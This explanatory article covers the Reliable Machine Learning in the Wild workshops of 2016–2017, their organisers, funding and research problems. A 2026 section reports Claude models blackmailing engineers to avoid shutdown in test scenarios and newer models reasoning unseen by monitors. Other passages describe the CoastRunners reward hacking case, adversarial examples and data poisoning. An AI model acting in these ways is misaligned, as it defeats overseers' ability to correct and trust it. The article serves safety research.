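# The Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshops, 2016 to 2017

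## What were the workshops, and who was behind them?

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was a series of three one-day research workshops held alongside large machine learning conferences in New York, Barcelona and Sydney between June 2016 and August 2017. In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The organisers wanted to know when people can trust a system that has performed well to keep doing so, especially in unfamiliar conditions or when someone wants it to fail. Their usual examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, where a failure can do serious harm. Some organisers had come to the question through worries about much more advanced AI, others through statistics or ordinary engineering.

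The New York and Sydney workshops were part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Barcelona workshop was part of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, known as NeurIPS since 2018). These are two of the field's main conferences.

### What a conference workshop is

A conference workshop is a themed meeting, usually a day long, attached to a larger conference, which supplies a room, handles registration and attracts the audience. The workshop's organisers do nearly everything else. For New York, ICML took proposals until 12 February 2016 and promised decisions by 18 March. Its workshop chairs looked for quality and a range of topics. The organisers of accepted workshops controlled format and content, "largely autonomous from the main conference", and had up to seven hours to fill with invited talks, short papers, posters and panels. ICML (2017) set much the same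 rules for Sydney and warned that speakers should not expect help with travel costs. NIPS (2016) called its workshops an informal forum, welcomed controversial issues and open problems as topics, and advised organisers to schedule no more than twelve talks a day.

The conference chose the workshop based on a proposal, and the organisers chose the papers. Neither step was as thorough as the full peer review for main conference papers. The final call for papers for Sydney, which Weller circulated for ICML (2017), set a limit of four pages. Review was not blind, so authors could put their names on their submissions, and they could expect an answer about two weeks after each of the two deadlines. Accepted work became a poster or a talk. The organisers of another New York workshop, in ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016), told authors that their papers would not appear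 in the official ICML proceedings, and they also accepted work already published elsewhere. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that helped sponsor the Barcelona meeting, credits the workshops in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* with providing "a publication venue". That is fair in the sense that researchers could show early work there and get comments on it, but acceptance did not certify that the results were right.

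The workshops gave the subject visibility, but they shared the attention with many others. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists the New York meeting as one of twelve on the same day, competing with a general deep learning workshop whose five organisers included three researchers from Facebook and Google DeepMind. Percy Liang, one of the reliability workshop's organisers, also helped organise a workshop on optimisation that day and gave an invited talk at a third, on interpretability. Barcelona was more crowded, with 28 workshops on the Friday. A place in such a programme suggests that the chairs thought the subject deserved a workshop, but it is weak evidence that the field as a whole cared about it.

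### Three meetings, nine organisers

| Meeting | Date and room | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, New York | 23 June 2016, Marriott, "Empire" | Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (Stanford), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Adrian Weller (Cambridge) |
| NIPS, Barcelona | 9 December 2016, Room 113 | Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley), David Duvenaud (Toronto), Adrian Weller (Cambridge) |
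| ICML, Sydney | 11 August 2017, Room C4.7 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, Adrian Weller, Smitha Milli |

The official programmes confirm these names: the New York list above, the workshop book that NIPS (2016) issued two days before its meeting, and the ICML (2017) programme.

While still a graduate student, Steinhardt co-organised all three workshops and posted the calls for the first two. Liang was his doctoral adviser, according to the biography in SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025). Weller was also involved in all three workshops, and lists them on the web page *Adrian Weller* among dozens of other events on fairness, privacy and the social effects of machine learning.

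The other organisers changed between workshops. Dietterich, an Oregon State professor and president of the main American AI society in 2015, was by far the most established organiser of the first workshop, in New York, but did not organise the later ones. Liang, a Stanford professor, helped to organise the New York and Barcelona workshops but not the 2017 workshop in Sydney. Hadfield-Menell was listed first in the Sydney programme.

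### The assumption they questioned

Liang briefly set out the problem in the slides for *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017). In a standard experiment, a researcher trains a model on some data and then scores it on data it has not seen. In the slides, p0 is the distribution of the training inputs and p1 is the distribution of the test inputs. A distribution describes how often each kind of input turns up. Classical statistical learning theory assumes that p0 = p1. If that holds, the test score is a fair estimate of how well the system will do in use, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise.

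An invented example shows what happens without it. Suppose a classifier that looks for pedestrians in camera images is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. If a share *q* of the images are foggy, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.60 × *q* = 0.95 − 0.35*q*.

A classifier that scores 94.3% when 2% of images are foggy scores 77.5% on a coast where half are, solely because of the extra fog.

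Collecting more test data of the same kind does not fix this. With 10,000 test images, 2% of them foggy, a developer would know the overall accuracy to within about half a percentage point, but the accuracy in fog only to within about seven points, because only 200 images show it. A developer who had thought to record the weather could at least recompute the average for a foggier place, provided some of the images showed fog.

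Researchers had already considered these problems. Liang and colleagues write that the usual approach is to assume p1 is close to p0 but not identical to it, which leaves out large changes such as disasters and determined adversaries. They add that a system that errs on 1% of inputs is safe only if nothing pushes it towards those inputs. An adversary will look for them, and an agent that is maximising some score may reach them without an adversary. In the fog example, an attacker who can choose the hour chooses fog, and accuracy is 60%. An attacker who can choose the individual image chooses one the classifier gets wrong, so average accuracy no longer shows how well the classifier will perform.

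Experiments by Dietterich's group also provided support. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports the group's tests of conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The guarantee held when every test item belonged to a class the model had trained on. But when the team tested a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) on items from new classes, it became very confident, as the amount of training data grew, that they belonged to classes it had trained on. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, behaved similarly on pictures from the computer game NetHack. The random forest result counts against the hope that scale alone will solve the problem.

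None of the workshops' topics was new in 2016. Liang and colleagues trace the idea of letting a model answer "don't know" back to 1970, and ICML held a separate workshop on anomaly detection the day after the New York meeting, with Dietterich as a keynote speaker. The organisers' contribution was to bring these separate lines of work together under one question, and to focus on cases where the change is large or the consequences of failure are serious.

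### MIRI's turn to machine learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, is the least expected name on the New York list. By Open Philanthropy's account, it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly explained and publicised those risks. It took its present name in 2013 and moved to highly theoretical technical research, very different from what most people at ICML did.

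On 4 May 2016, seven weeks before the New York workshop, Taylor announced a second research programme. MIRI (2016) said that half of the team (Taylor, Critch and Patrick LaVictoire) would spend most of at least the next year on it. The premise was that something like present-day machine learning might one day produce AI with general reasoning ability, and the programme listed eight problems that would then matter. The first is very close to the workshop's own problem. A classifier might learn to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank stands under cloud and every scene without a tank is sunny. A tank in sunshine is then ambiguous, because the training data fit "tank" and "cloudy day" equally well. A cloud detector would get a perfect score on a test set with the same coincidence. Taylor wanted a system that would notice the ambiguity and ask about it.

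Other items were further from ordinary machine learning, such as designing a system with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown. But Taylor argued that the new programme would make it easier to collaborate with machine learning researchers than MIRI's work on logic and game theory had. Taylor also thanked Steinhardt, and Chris Olah and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, for discussions.

The contact came before the announcement, as Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), the call for papers for New York, went out on 5 April and already named Critch and Taylor as organisers. In July the two of them, with LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote up the eight problems as a report, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced. In an August strategy update, MIRI (2016) forecast only "modest progress" and pointed to how new the work was. Two of the six organisers in New York were from MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was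 an organiser in Barcelona or Sydney. The series was therefore not a MIRI project, though MIRI had a real presence in New York and probably gained a useful introduction there.

### Who paid

Most of the New York organisers had a funder in common, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In 2015 the institute ran a grant competition for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". It picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy's part was $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015).

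| Recipient | Recommended grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | $255,160 | Detecting failures and coping with changed conditions |
| Benja Fallenstein (MIRI) | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligent AI with human interests |
| Tom Dietterich | $200,000 | Acting safely among "unknown unknowns" |
| Jacob Steinhardt | $88,050 | A summer school for gifted teenagers |
| Adrian Weller | $50,000 | AI agents that police other AI agents |

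Four of the six New York organisers held grants in their own names. The other two, Critch and Taylor, worked at an institute that held one. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016) lists papers by both among that grant's results.

Liang's project covered much the same subject as the workshop. Its abstract, in Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, opens with machine learning's "tacit assumption" that training and test conditions are similar, and describes the resulting failures as often silent. Steinhardt's grant supported a two-week programme unrelated to this kind of research. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, explains that Steinhardt and his fellow organiser Critch founded the programme with three others in 2012, so the two had been working together for years.

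The evidence does not show that the grants paid for the New York workshop. Kumar (2016) lists the workshop among the grant activities in *AI Researcher Percy Liang* and in the profiles of Dietterich and Weller (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Adrian Weller*). But all three lists also include a conference at New York University in January 2016, a month before ICML's deadline for workshop proposals, and none gives sums for the events. They look like records of what grant holders took part in. Kumar's lists for Steinhardt and MIRI omit the workshop.

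In Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), the organisers of the Barcelona workshop thank three supporters: the Open Philanthropy Project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also based at Cambridge. They give no amounts. Speakers' travel is a likely use of the money, since NIPS did not pay for it and noted that some workshops had raised outside funds to cover it. According to a May 2016 newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site, Open Philanthropy had made AI risk its top focus for the year. It funded Liang directly in 2017. The calls for New York and Sydney name no sponsor.

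## What problems did the workshops ask researchers to solve?

The organisers' list of problems grew with each workshop. Steinhardt's New York call had three headings: robustness, adaptation and monitoring. The Barcelona call, which Steinhardt posted in September 2016, had five, and Steinhardt and the other Sydney organisers listed seven. The early headings mostly concern systems that meet conditions their designers did not plan for, while some of the later ones concern systems whose designers gave them the wrong goal.

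| Topic | New York call | Barcelona call | Barcelona official abstract | Sydney call | Sydney official abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adaptation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitoring | yes | yes | yes | yes | in passing |
| Awareness | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Value learning or alignment | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Reward hacking | – | – | – | yes | – |
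| Human factors | – | – | – | yes | yes |

Robustness covered strange or hostile inputs, and training data that depends on the system's own behaviour, as when users change what they do because a system is judging them. Adaptation meant coping with large changes, up to what the New York organisers called "zero distributional overlap" between training and test data. Monitoring covered how people could judge for themselves whether a large system still worked, and how they could step in if it did not.

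The Barcelona workshop introduced awareness as a heading, under which it placed a question the New York organisers had asked under robustness, how to identify bad inputs and take "appropriately conservative actions". The Barcelona organisers also asked how a system could detect that its model was misspecified (no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data) or poorly calibrated (its stated confidence does not match how often it is right). Value learning also grew out of an earlier question, how an agent should act under "uncertainty about the loss function" (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), which the organisers had asked in New York. In Barcelona they asked how to make a system reflect the values of the people who use it.

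The official conference abstracts are narrower than the mailed calls. The Barcelona abstract on the NIPS site lists four of the mailed call's five aspects and omits value learning. The Sydney abstract on the ICML site matches the opening of the mailed call, which has three aspects and a sentence on human factors. Value alignment and reward hacking appear only in a list of questions further down that call.

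All three calls include the question of how an agent should act in "radically new contexts", along with the one about conservative actions. These questions are close to "safe exploration", the usual name for learning by trial and error without taking actions that cause serious harm, but no call uses that phrase. An exploring agent creates much of the novelty itself by trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them, while the calls mostly describe novelty that comes from outside.

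### Training for the worst plausible conditions

Two of the organisers were working on technical answers of their own. In the grant abstract that Kumar reproduces, Liang proposed to stop training models for a single target distribution and to use minimax optimisation to find models suited to any distribution within a "safe" family. Ordinary training picks the model setting θ with the smallest average loss on the training distribution. Minimax training solves

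min over θ of [ max over *p* in *P* of E_p ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on an input *x* whose right answer is *y*, E_p is the average over examples drawn from distribution *p*, and *P* is the set of distributions the designer wants to prepare for. For each θ, the inner step finds the distribution in *P* on which that model has the highest average loss. The outer step then picks the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach's origins outside machine learning, to statistics, operations research and control theory, and call *P* the ambiguity set.

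The result of minimax training depends heavily on how the designer chooses *P*. The pedestrian classifier from the earlier fog example is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. A second classifier might be right 90% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog. If 2% of images have fog, the first scores 94.3% and the second 89.8%, so ordinary training selects the first. If *P* contains every fog share from zero to a half, the first classifier's worst score is 77.5% and the second's is 85%, so minimax training selects the second. If *P* stops at a 10% fog share, the worst scores are 91.5% and 89%, so minimax training selects the first. The choice changes when the largest fog share in *P* passes 20%, and the designer cannot determine the right limit from the data.

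A very large *P* can make the criterion too strict to compare classifiers. If *P* includes distributions that put all their weight on one input, the criterion becomes what *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) presents as worst-case robust optimisation. Both pedestrian classifiers get some image wrong, so both would score zero. A small *P* protects only against the distributions it contains, so neither classifier gets any guarantee about snow.

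One common solution is to build *P* from the training data. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies two such sets. With the first, training minimises the average loss on the fraction of examples the model handles worst. The second contains distributions within a fixed statistical distance of the training data. The paper's algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that process the full dataset at every step, which makes computation less of an obstacle. But both sets only reweight the training examples and cannot add a kind of input that was missing from them, so they do not help with the zero-overlap case in the New York call.

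### Estimating errors without the right answers

The second approach is to estimate how badly an existing model is performing, without changing it. A developer who deploys a model in a new setting can usually collect plenty of inputs but few correct labels. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed how to estimate the model's average loss from the unlabelled inputs alone. This requires some assumption, since the correct labels could otherwise be anything. They assumed that each input splits into three parts, or views, which are independent once the true label is fixed, and that each view contributes a separate term to the loss.

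Liang and colleagues gave the intuition in their slides that the error is probably low when the three views agree and high when they disagree. In an invented example, a car has a camera, a radar and a heat sensor, and each guesses whether a pedestrian is ahead. They are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether or not a pedestrian is there, and they make their mistakes independently. Nobody knows these accuracies, but anyone can count how often two sensors agree. The camera and radar agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The camera and heat sensor agree 66% of the time, and the radar and heat sensor 62%.

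A sensor's advantage over guessing is twice its accuracy minus one. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the mistakes are independent, each of these is the product of two sensors' advantages, so the camera's advantage squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This gives the camera an advantage of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90% without using any labels.

The full method handles many classes and graded scores instead of plain guesses:

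1. For every unlabelled input, compute the score that each view gives to each possible label. Average these scores over all the inputs, and do the same for the products of scores from two views and from three.
2. Treat the averages as equations. The unknowns are π_j, how common class *j* is, and M_v(*i*, *j*), the average score that view *v* gives to label *i* when the truth is *j*. Independence means that the three-view average for labels *a*, *b* and *c* equals the sum over *j* of π_j × M₁(*a*, *j*) × M₂(*b*, *j*) × M₃(*c*, *j*). A technique known as tensor decomposition solves for the unknowns.
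3. Decide which solved class goes with which label. The equations cannot settle this, just as the camera's advantage above could have been −0.8. Steinhardt and Liang take the matching that gives the lowest loss, which is correct as long as the model is still roughly in line with the true labels.
4. Add up the scores that the views give to the true label, weighted by how common each class is, and subtract the total from the part of the loss that does not depend on the label.

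The guarantee is unusual because it holds even when the new data does not resemble the training data at all, and regardless of how the developer built the model. The number of inputs needed grows with the number of classes but not with the size of the input or the model.

In the experiment, Steinhardt and Liang trained on 10,000 handwritten digits and dimmed the test images by increasing amounts. Their estimates of the loss were accurate throughout. They then used the method to retrain the model without labels. The retrained model did worse than the original when the dimming was slight, but far better as the dimming grew, coming close to a model trained on the test conditions. However, to make the views independent, they had built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works when its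 assumption holds, but not how often real data satisfy it.

The assumption can fail dangerously. If fog hides a pedestrian from all three sensors, they all report a clear road, and the estimated accuracy rises while the real accuracy falls. In the extreme case, three copies of a sensor that is right 60% of the time always give the same output, and the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. Steinhardt and Liang give a milder example in which people write the digit 4 in more than one style, so the views remain dependent even after the label is fixed. They can correct for this if the scores also contain enough information to tell the styles apart. They called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of the framework and left open what happens when the views are partly dependent.

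### The five problems in *Concrete Problems*

Steinhardt and five co-authors also published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) in the same month as the New York workshop. The paper is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sets out five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The first two problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. A designer can penalise broken vases but cannot list everything else worth protecting. Penalising every change to the room does not work, because the robot would try to prevent changes that people make. No call has a heading for side effects, and the nearest match is the question in the Barcelona and Sydney calls about learning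 a value function that "captures and balances all relevant considerations".

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes. Only the Sydney organisers listed this problem by name, and they linked to a real case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress in the race. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. Unlike in the fog example, the agent was in the same game it had trained on and did very well by the measure it had trained on.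 More training data would not have helped, because the score was a poor measure of whether the agent was winning the race.

Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are sound but too much work to check often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object. Amodei and colleagues suggested training agents that see their true reward only occasionally and must learn which easily checked signs predict it. Monitoring is the closest heading in the calls, but its questions are about judging a system already in use, whereas scalable oversight is mainly about training one.

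The safe exploration problem asks how a cleaning robot can try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in a socket. When the possible disasters are few and known in advance, engineers can program the robot to avoid them, as when a robot helicopter is programmed to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues expected this approach to fail for something like a power grid, and suggested practicing in simulation or within limits where any mistake is recoverable.

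"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" overlaps most with the workshops' calls on distributional shift, which covers most of robustness, awareness and adaptation. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often does well on new data and can detect when it is doing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. A standard remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. It assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed, which nobody can check without labels, and it becomes unreliable when the old and new inputs are very different. The paper presents unsupervised risk estimation as one way around these limits. It describes the question of how an agent should act after detecting that its predictions are unreliable as mostly unexplored.

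The workshops covered deliberate attacks more fully than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues. The organisers asked about hostile inputs, corrupted data and users who behave strategically, while the paper mentioned security only in a short list of related fields.

### Where the questions stand in 2026

Detecting kinds of object that were absent from the training data proved difficult. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a classifier that identified 54 kinds of freshwater insect with about 90% accuracy. The United States has some 1,200 species, and early tests of telling new kinds from known ones gave an error rate of 20%, which was too high for practical use. Deep learning did not remove the problem. In a test with 80 known and 20 new classes of image, two standard outlier detectors did no better than guessing. The best method scored 0.72 on a scale where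 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dietterich attributes this to networks detecting when familiar features are missing but not responding to unfamiliar ones, so an elephant with wings is still classified as an elephant. Those tests used image classifiers much older than today's systems. Dietterich expected large models trained on very broad data to do better, because they can represent far more of the world, but warned that what they learn may be unreliable.

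Researchers now also study how shift affects language models' behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attributed this mainly to safety training that had used almost only ordinary chat, whereas the model in the scenarios acted on its own with software tools. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar scenarios reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using examples that also explained the reasons for good conduct reduced the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as using the larger set, but took roughly a twenty-eighth of the data and gave better results on a broader audit.

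This is good evidence that some training carries over to new situations, but training often doesn't. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems may speed up the search for methods that carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a held-out test and on larger models, and they outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

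Reward hacking remains an unsolved problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning it in training tasks that encourage it. Monitoring has become harder in at least one respect. People often check a language model by reading its written reasoning, but according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity.

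## What was presented?

The presentations are well documented only for the Barcelona workshop, where the conference kept a list of talks and some of the papers are public. One of the New York workshop's organisers wrote a short summary of it, and even less is available about the Sydney workshop.

### New York: four topics and two pieces of advice

ICML's listing for the New York workshop includes no speakers or papers, and no reliable list of them has been found elsewhere. The best account is a paragraph in Kumar's profile of Dietterich that lists four discussion topics.

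One topic was how to estimate causal effects from different kinds of data, such as A/B tests (which give two versions of something to randomly chosen groups) and ordinary medical records. An invented example shows why this matters for reliability. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and to 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% among the severely ill and from 80% to 90% among the mildly ill. But only 58 of the 100 treated patients recover, compared with 70 of the 100 untreated, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. A model trained only on treatment and outcome will predict recovery reasonably well as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. But a hospital that used the model to decide who gets the drug would stop giving a drug that works.

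Another topic was how to train classifiers that withstand attacks on both test data and training data. For example, a spammer attacks the test data by misspelling the words that a filter looks for. The spammer can also attack the training data, which is known as poisoning, by sending junk mail full of ordinary words so that a filter trained on it starts to block ordinary mail.

The participants also discussed reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, with objectives that take risk into account. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. It earns 10 points on every trip by the first. On the second, it earns 12 points on 99 trips out of 100 and loses 100 points on the remaining trip. The second route has the higher average, 10.88, so an ordinary agent takes it. An agent that maximises its average over the worst 5% of trips takes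 the first route, because that average is 10 for the first and −10.4 for the second. The summary singles out cases where the model is misspecified or the agent sees only part of its situation. These cases are hard because the choice depends on how often the rare loss happens, and the agent has little data on that.

The last topic was how to guarantee that a learned policy obeys rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Such a rule might require a robot never to enter a junction until the light is green, or always to return to its charger eventually. The setting was a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. This fits the official abstract's call for methods that "can provide performance guarantees". But the proof applies only to the model, so a real robot may still break the rule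 if it has learned the wrong probabilities.

The participants advised developers to use a red team, a group that attacks the system, in this case by altering or poisoning its data. They also said developers should make sure they are measuring the right data. The hospital above was not, because it recorded treatment and recovery but not severity. Dietterich, a senior researcher, thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions and that the work was excellent, but Dietterich had helped to organise the day and gave this opinion in an account of a grant's results.

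### Barcelona: attackers, objectives and engineering

The Barcelona programme had at least four invited talks, two of them about security. Ian Goodfellow's *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* discussed a weakness that had made many researchers doubt image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier misclassifies it.

A simple invented classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the score. Each change adds only 0.0002, but together they add 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A developer who tested the classifier with random noise would find it very stable,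 although an attacker could shift its score a hundred times as far. Adversarial training generates such altered pictures during training and teaches the model to give them the right label. It is a form of the minimax training described earlier, with the worst case taken over small changes to each picture, and has the same limit.

Tygar (2016), a computer security researcher, gave the other security talk, which the programme lists without a title. In a contributed talk, *Summoning Demons*, Octavian Suciu (2016) discussed exploitable bugs in machine learning software. This is a different threat from Goodfellow's, in which an adversarial picture exploits what the model has learned. Adversarial training does not fix software bugs, and an attacker who finds one in the code that loads pictures may be able to crash the program or change its output however well the model was trained.

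The other two invited talks were about objectives and engineering. Anca Dragan (2016), a roboticist who also co-authored the 2017 paper on obedience discussed below, gave *Learning Reliable Objectives*. Martin Zinkevich (2016), who has written extensive advice on building models for real products, gave *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning*. A panel then discussed *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?* Most of the 29 papers that CSER counts probably appeared as posters. Judging by NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlights III* (2016), there were at least three rounds of very short talks for authors to advertise them.

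Three of those papers reached a wider audience through Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, which picked six papers relevant to long-term safety from the whole conference. All three are about agents that learn from reward or from people. The selection was personal, and Jan Leike and Zachary Lipton, who each had a paper on the list, gave feedback on the post.

### A learner that forgets its disasters

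By 2016 deep reinforcement learning had succeeded at Atari games and Go, and researchers were trying it on robots and self-driving cars. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) found that on two very simple problems such a learner kept repeating disasters, even after many of them.

They studied the deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard method at the time. A neural network estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well from then on. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. Training then moves the estimate towards a target. Leaving out the usual discount on future reward, the target is

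*y* = *r* + max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*)

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *s′* is the state it has reached.

An older kind of learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so what it learns at the edge of a cliff stays in the table while it is elsewhere. A neural network is practical when there are too many states for a table, but it uses the same weights for all of them, so each update made on safe ground also shifts the estimates at the cliff edge. While the agent still falls now and then, the falls correct those estimates. Once it has learned to keep away, nothing corrects them, and they can drift until the edge looks attractive again.

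DQNs usually train on stored past experience as well as on the latest turn, but this only delays the problem. If an agent falls 500 times in its first 100,000 turns and never again, falls make up 0.5% of its experience at that point and 0.005% after ten million turns. The agent causes this distribution shift itself by avoiding falls. Lipton and colleagues named the resulting cycle of learning, forgetting and falling after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll a boulder up a hill for ever.

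Their own test problem, Adventure Seeker, is very simple. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 up or down, with random noise of similar size, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it passes either end, it falls and the game ends. The best policy is to climb below some threshold and descend above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it alternated between that policy and always climbing. The rate of falls settled at a constant level. The same thing happened on Cart-Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it.

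The remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the danger model, which predicts how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of moves, the fear radius. It works as follows:

1. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it, as many as the fear radius, on a danger list. It puts the earlier states from that game on a safe list.
2. After every turn, the program trains the danger model on a batch of states drawn half from each list. The model's output for a state, *d*(*s*), is a probability between 0 and 1.
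3. When the program updates the DQN, it lowers the target by that probability times a constant λ, the fear factor:

*y* = *r* + max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*) − λ · *d*(*s′*)

For a move that ends in catastrophe, the target is just *r* − λ.

Catastrophes supply half of each batch the danger model trains on, however rare they become in the agent's recent experience, so the model is much less likely to forget them. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5 and λ to 40. If the danger model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a state near the top, the target falls by 12. The reward is at most 1 per turn, so this drop is at least as much as the agent could collect in 12 turns. This gives the agent a strong reason to turn back without having to fall again.

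Agents with intrinsic fear did much better than the ordinary DQN on both problems. In Adventure Seeker, they all stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents with intrinsic fear had only a few hundred catastrophes and then survived for millions of turns, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the danger model's estimate rose above 0.5 only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, the estimate was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the agent a more useful signal. Lipton and colleagues therefore lengthened the radius to 20. Early games last fewer than 20 moves, so every state in them then counted as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues solved this by raising λ gradually over a million steps.

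They also tried the more obvious remedy of replaying past failures more often, but it did no better than the DQN. This strengthens the case for a separate danger model, though the evidence comes from toy problems and small networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. In the Atari game Seaquest, added in a later version of the paper, the fearful agents had about as many catastrophes as the ordinary ones but scored much higher. They seem to have had fewer catastrophes early on and more later, in exchange for reward.

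The method needs no map of the dangerous states, but it does need a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, such as an impact sensor in a car. Somebody also has to choose a fear radius that suits the problem. There must be a good policy that never comes close to disaster, and there would be none if the treasure lay on the cliff's edge. Lipton and colleagues expected the method to fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, since there are then no warning states to learn to avoid. The agent also still has to learn from catastrophes that actually happen, and a few hundred of them are acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

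Researchers have continued to use fear as a training signal. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) cites other methods of this kind, including one that uses a fear-based reward as a barrier and another built around a "fear field". The DQN now belongs to an earlier generation of systems, but the underlying problem is more general, because any network that keeps learning from its own behaviour can lose skills it no longer uses.

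### Agents that influence what they are told to do

Intrinsic fear works with a given reward. The other two papers on Krakovna's list are about agents that have to learn from people what the reward should be, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike looked at an agent that does this while already trying to earn the reward. Krakovna writes that they studied its incentive to manipulate the learning process and ways to reduce that incentive.

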